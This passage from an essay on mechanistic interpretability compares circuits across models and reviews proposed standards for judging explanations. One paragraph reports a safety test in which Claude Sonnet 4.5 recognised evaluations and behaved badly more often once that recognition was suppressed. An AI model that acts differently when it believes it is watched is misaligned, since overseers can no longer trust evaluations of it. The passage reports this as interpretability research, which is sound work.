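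The five models came from a different training recipe, so that is not a difference between seeds. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three. But a count with a threshold can exaggerate a small difference. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another, the first will seem to need a third head. The count also covers only the last token, so it leaves out earlier steps such as detecting the repeated name. Models with different counts may follow the same algorithm, as the invented model with two copying heads does.

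### One network, several explanations

When a researcher finds different circuits in two models that do the same thing, the models may have different mechanisms (multiple realizability), or the evidence about each model may allow more than one explanation (non-identifiability). The researcher has to consider both possibilities, because the same search might have found either circuit in either model.

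In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. None of the larger networks they tested had exactly one circuit interpretation.

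These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many explanations can fit by coincidence. When the researchers trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But the number rose steeply with network size, and 3,209 circuits fitted the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

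Some of the circuits that researchers find in a single model may be different descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, continuing a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each circuit also worked on the other tokens, so the difference isn't enough to show that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

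A control experiment makes this result more convincing. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. These models used different components for the two tasks, and the same tests detected the difference. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the Pythia models might still treat rare tokens differently in ways that a diagram of connections between whole components cannot show.

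### What makes two algorithms the same?

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's activity. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable and changing the matching activity always lead to the same output. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the result.

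One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The researcher runs a base input of 0 and 0 and a donor input of 1 and 1, then copies the donor's value for the first check into the base run:

| | At least one input is 1 | Not both inputs are 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: 0 and 0 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Donor input: 1 and 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Base, with the donor's first value | Yes | Yes | 1 |

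The algorithm predicts an output of 1, although both inputs normally give 0. Another algorithm checks separately whether only the first value in an input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both checks give "no" for both inputs, so swapping either result from one input to the other should leave the output at 0. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, but they predict different outputs when an experimenter changes an intermediate result.

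Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Researchers can use it to compare networks regardless of where their parts are. Two networks run the same algorithm, at the chosen level of detail, if both match it under these swaps. This resembles Putnam's idea of a functional state but adds an experimental test.

Passing the test is not conclusive, however. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their XOR network, and both passed. They found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network's activity, all with perfect interchange accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result: if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on the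 indirect-object task using language models with random weights. A flexible enough matching can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Putnam raised a similar worry in 1988, arguing that on a loose enough definition every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer.

One reply is to allow only simple matchings, such as directions in the network's activity. The proof no longer holds under this restriction, but the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information in that simple form. If that assumption is wrong, real algorithms will be missed. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network as a control. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and to show that any component they leave out of an explanation has no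 causal role.

On a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if each one lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a model's answer. But if two explanations predict different results from an untried intervention, at least one of them is wrong about the network.

### How many experiments does a claim need?

He and colleagues ask when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism, and how many it takes. They compare the real mechanism with every mechanism that would make the claim false. *D*\* measures how much information an average trial provides for telling the real one from the hardest of these to rule out, if the researcher chooses the best mix of experiments. If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise,

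average number of trials ≥ log(1 ÷ α) ÷ *D*\*

where α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a particular set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts, with a 5% risk of error. The minimum depends on the true success rate:

| True success rate | *D*\* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
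| 91% | 0.0006 | About 5,200 |

At exactly 90% the claim is false and *D*\* is zero. Close to the threshold, halving the distance to it means that establishing the claim takes about four times as many prompts. Researchers commonly read a success rate off a batch of prompts, and near the threshold this can easily lead them to the wrong conclusion. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, researchers using this method would still have accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

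The theory also explains why behaviour alone cannot settle whether two models work the same way. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produced identical outputs a fixed time after each input. *D*\* is zero for experiments that only set the input and read that output, so they cannot tell the networks apart. Recording a single internal unit was enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

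The number of interventions needed to establish a claim depends on how the claim is worded. A researcher can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. The team tested their method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They established 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, and for 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered in advance. They found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads at the last token in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in related models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

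This improves on reporting a score without saying how reliable it is. But it does not make an explanation unique, because another pair of heads might also be enough. It also does not show what the heads compute. The statement about Qwen could be true whether the three models use one algorithm or several.

### Does variation count against mechanistic explanation?

On the pessimistic view, circuits are like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. If every training run produces a different mechanism, researchers will have to start again with each new model, and a finding about GPT-2 small will be of mostly historical interest. On the optimistic view, researchers can use the variation to decide which details to leave out. If different heads keep implementing the same algorithm, the explanation should include the algorithm but not the heads.

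The evidence mostly favours the optimistic view about where parts are located. The evidence about algorithms is less clear, since researchers have compared whole algorithms across many seeds only in very small networks. Even there, a shared description leaves out differences that affect how confident a network is about particular sums. Kim's dilemma is also less troubling for networks than for minds, because there are possibilities between one universal mechanism and none. An explanation might cover every model trained with a certain recipe but fail for other recipes, and researchers can find the boundary by training more models.

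Comparing seeds also helps to identify what caused a capability to form. The heads that Trott tracked formed at about the same time in every seed, so what the runs shared, such as the training text and the architecture, must explain most of the timing. But which head specialised varied from seed to seed. The heads in a layer start with the same design and different random weights, so a small early advantage may decide which one specialises, and only the details of that particular run could explain the outcome.

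If the same training recipe produces one algorithm in some runs and another in the rest, the causal history also has to explain how often each one appears. Zhong and colleagues began to do this by showing that the amount of ordinary attention and the width of the network affect how often networks learn each of two algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza. Explaining why a particular network near the boundary learned one rather than the other would also require its starting weights.

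Before looking for the cause of a difference, researchers need to check that the mechanism changed. In one of the models He and colleagues studied, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. The change in size shows only that the best pair's success rate fell below 95% and later rose above it again. Someone who compared two of those checkpoints might still search the training text for whatever had added a head to the circuit.

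## What standards have researchers proposed?

Two teams studied networks that combine shuffles and gave explanations that seemed incompatible, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from that dispute and proposes criteria for judging any explanation of a network. Other researchers have proposed rules for wording causal claims, or tests of what an explanation lets people predict or do. Most of these proposals are about finished models.

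### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the four conditions in their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under these conditions, a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself (model-level), refer to real entities in it (ontic), trace causes (causal-mechanistic) and be falsifiable. A model-level explanation cannot rest on the software around the network, such as the rule that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon, not just cite correlations or general laws.

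The companion paper also distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. A program that looks up each resident in a list could be behaviourally faithful to the Oslo model without being explanatorily faithful. The paper argues that each model has a unique internal explanation to match. Even if that is true, researchers may be unable to identify it, as with the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed every interchange test.

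Several valid explanations may compete, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true:

| Virtue | An explanation has it if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the existing data probable |
| Precision | Its predictions are narrow and rule out a lot |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given what else we know |
| Descriptiveness and power | It accounts well for observations one at a time |
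| Co-explanation and unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It posits few entities, or has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
| Being hard to vary | Changing its details makes it worse |
| Nomologicity | It appeals to general principles about networks |

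They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. They define the last of these with a score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose an account of the Oslo circuit takes 200 bits to write down and gives the model's observed answers a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus the account's length in bits, which is −100 − 200 = −300. Adding the exception "unless the resident's name is rare" takes another 30 bits. If the exception makes the observed answers 2¹⁰ times as probable, the score falls to −320, and the original account is better. If it makes them 2⁵⁰ times as probable, the score rises to −280, and the original account was missing something.

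These scores are hard to calculate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. The virtues are useful as a checklist, and they apply to accounts of training as easily as to accounts of circuits. Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, for example, has the virtue of fruitfulness because it predicted that networks would go back to memorising on small training sets.

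### Stating what a causal claim assumes

A claim can meet all four conditions and still go further than the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
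| Association | A classifier can tell from the activations whether the model will refuse |
| Intervention | Changing these activations makes the model refuse more often |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, changing these activations would have made it refuse |

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. For the Oslo circuit, the quantity might be the average change in the margin of "Oslo" over "Rome", and the intervention might be patching from a prompt about Ben. The explanations they cannot tell apart would include any other set of heads that gives the same results.

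In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that between 47% and 54% used wording that could imply a higher rung than the method supports. Language models annotated the claims. They counted words such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, and did not lower the rung when a paper hedged. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy.

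They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for individual attention heads, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head ablated. Claims about a concept such as honesty are harder to verify, because nobody knows which change to the activations would alter only honesty.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from economics. Economists who make a causal claim normally state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the data support that claim and not a rival one. A patching experiment, for instance, might assume that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant one. A high faithfulness score does not test the second assumption.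 Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, what would count against each, and how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Their larger audit reported no such section in any of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would not have seen a section in the main text.

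Lin and Liu say that the paper on indirect objects, one of the ten, should have listed the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. But Wang and colleagues had already tested something very close to this, which they called completeness, and reported the gaps they found. A numbered list would only have made the problem easier to see.

Disclosing assumptions could help more with claims about training, because a single intervention changes so much. The central assumption in the BERT experiment is that the penalty harmed grammar only by suppressing attention between grammatically linked words. Stating this assumption lets readers ask what else the penalty changed.

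Stating assumptions does not stop researchers from weakening a claim after it fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore recommends fixing numerical pass marks before the analysis. Barez and colleagues propose a fuller set of tests, and want researchers to report all the results and not only the favourable ones. The tests cover whether estimated effects match real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it is stable across seeds and rewordings, whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether it helps people predict what the model will do. They measure specificity as

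specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose removing three heads lowers accuracy on cities by 80 percentage points and accuracy on proverbs by 10. The specificity is 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89. If accuracy instead falls by 10 points on each of ten control tasks, the specificity of the same heads is 80 ÷ 180, or 0.44. Barez and colleagues accept that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that any pass mark may be somewhat arbitrary.

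### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues think that asking why a finished model gave a certain answer has some use but is limited as science. They would rather ask why the model developed that behaviour. They propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it starts.
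- **Intervene:** recognise during training that a model is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Researchers can forecast a large model's loss fairly well from its size and the computation available, but other properties are harder to forecast. Biderman and colleagues describe a hypothesis that models are more likely to memorise text they see later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the hypothesis. Nobody can yet predict which passages a large model will memorise. Designing training to give a model a chosen property is even harder. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession at a chosen rate, and matching that rate in the training images is not enough.

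Biderman and colleagues warn that these abilities are necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient. A curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it, and someone could find a training recipe by trying thousands of settings without knowing why it works. The goal is a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes that such a theory should start from the equations of training, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and state where it stops applying. It would explain how mechanisms form and show when interpretability researchers' usual assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a capability depends on a small, identifiable part of the network.

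The theory would mostly describe averages and other broad statistics, so it might explain when copying heads usually form but not which heads do the copying in a particular model. That would be a reasonable limitation for predicting the next model, but it would leave part of a particular model's history unexplained.

### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

All these standards take a lot of work to meet, and some researchers doubt that the work is worthwhile. Neel Nanda, who helped discover how a small transformer does modular addition, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

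Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, but found it hard to say how useful a better reconstruction score was. They learned more by trying to use the method, for example when classifiers built on it mostly did no better on new kinds of text.

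Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to behave perfectly, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing only two prompts, and understood little else about how the model recognised tests.

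The example also shows why causal standards matter even to someone who only wants a useful result. If the subtraction damaged the model's judgement in some other way, the 8% figure would not reflect how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

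Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to say what decision a finding supports, test it, and compare the result with simpler methods such as rewording the prompt. They accept that exploratory work has value even if it leads to no immediate action. They also argue that applications provide evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

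An explanation's usefulness can be weaker evidence of its truth than it seems. One example is Mamba, an alternative to the transformer whose design drew on research into induction heads. Later experiments contradicted the claim that those heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning. The research was still useful, probably because Mamba's designers needed only the part that was right, which was that language models benefit from being able to copy earlier text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness, which seems the right weight to give it, because usefulness is a reason to believe an explanation but does not show which parts are true.

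Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Such a fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working. Someone who understands why a method works has a better chance of applying it to future models, or at least of noticing before it fails. Gao wants researchers to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient, and to use increasingly strict tests.

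At the end of 2025, according to Gao, every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests anyone could think of, but there had been progress on weaker tests. The circuit for indirect objects contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harder ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general text rather than only over prompts for the task. However, they trained new models to have very few connections, so the result does not show that ordinary models contain such simple circuits.

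One reply to Gao's post objects that complete understanding is impossible, because a person would need to know the whole model to be sure that no other part of it invalidates an answer. Backup attention heads and heads that work against the right answer make this a problem in practice too.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, and does not say that ambitious work should stop. Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress. They mainly disagree about whether partial understanding will keep working as models change, and experiments on today's models can only partly settle that.

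The proposals would reject different claims:

| Proposal | A claim it would reject | Does it cover acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A part matters because its activity correlates with the answer | The virtues can, but the four conditions are for trained networks |
| Joshi and colleagues | These heads are the only mechanism, because patching them changes the answer | Written for finished models, but researchers could apply it to training |
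| Lin and Liu | A circuit causes a behaviour, with a faithfulness score as the only support | As above |
| Barez and colleagues | A circuit explains a task, when removing it harms every task equally | These tests mostly do not |
| Biderman and colleagues | We understand a behaviour that we cannot forecast or influence | Yes |
| *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* | A story about training that makes no quantitative prediction | Yes, mainly for broad patterns |
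| Google DeepMind and Orgad and colleagues | A method is better, although it helps with no task | If someone uses the finding to change training |
| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | A circuit is complete, although the model's performance falls when everything else is ablated | No |

### Does the right standard depend on the use?

If these proposals serve different purposes, there may be no single right standard. Joshi and colleagues give this view some support by suggesting that steering a model requires only finding a group of related directions, while editing a single fact requires isolating individual elements. Similarly, the right standard for explaining a capability might depend on whether developers want to forecast, prevent or understand it.

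Researchers can forecast a capability without knowing its causes if they have a measurement that works on new runs and predicts better than a simple guess, such as the average time that earlier runs took. Suppose accuracy on the city prompts always starts to rise sharply about 1,500 steps after the labelling head reaches a certain strength. The head's strength would be a good basis for a forecast even if a common cause produced both changes. But if developers changed the training text, the common cause might affect only one of them, and the forecast would fail without warning. Knowing the causes would help developers judge which changes they could make without undermining the forecast.

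To prevent a capability, developers need an intervention that works, and evidence that it has not merely delayed or hidden the capability or damaged the model in other ways. Knowing one circuit would not be enough, because another head might take over if they suppressed the labelling head. Prevention has to block every route to the capability, so it requires more than explaining how one model acquired it. But if models never learn the task when developers remove certain text, developers can prevent the capability by removing that text, without knowing any of the routes.

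To understand how a model acquired a capability, researchers need to know what the capability consists of, what in training produced it, and what would have happened if training had been different. They could know all this about one run and still be unable to predict the next one if the outcome depended on the random seed.

The evidence people need therefore depends on what they want to do. The three uses can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because each requires something that another does not. But the use does not change whether a causal statement is true. A developer can act on a reliable forecast, but that does not make the forecast an explanation. A sailor can likewise use a tide table without knowing about the moon's gravity.

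### Two verdicts on one claim

Suppose the researcher with the two checkpoints writes, "This circuit's formation explains the model's new ability." They have ablated and patched the three heads at step 6,000, filled in the missing steps between prompt and answer, and tested the account on new prompts. They have also shown that the circuit forms as accuracy rises in all 17 successful seeds. They have not forecast anything or changed any model's training.

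Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions would accept the circuit as an explanation of how the later model answers. It is about the network, refers to real heads, traces the causes of the answer, and could have failed the tests. By Biderman and colleagues' standard, the researcher has described the result of training but shown little understanding of how it came about. More evidence would affect the two verdicts differently:

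| Additional evidence | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions | Biderman and colleagues' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit also predicts which prompts the later model will get wrong | Stronger support | No change, because this concerns a finished model |
| The labelling head's strength at step 3,000 forecasts when new runs will succeed | Little change, because this is a correlation | Some ability to predict |
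| Strengthening that head during training makes the ability appear earlier | Little change to the account of how the model answers | Some ability to intervene |

Some of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "new ability" in the claim. If it means the later model's correct answers, the circuit explains them, but the circuit's formation adds nothing to the explanation, since a copy given the same weights without training would answer the same way. If it means the change between the two checkpoints, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a continuous causal chain would also count against the claim, because the chain would have to include the training text and the updates that built the circuit.
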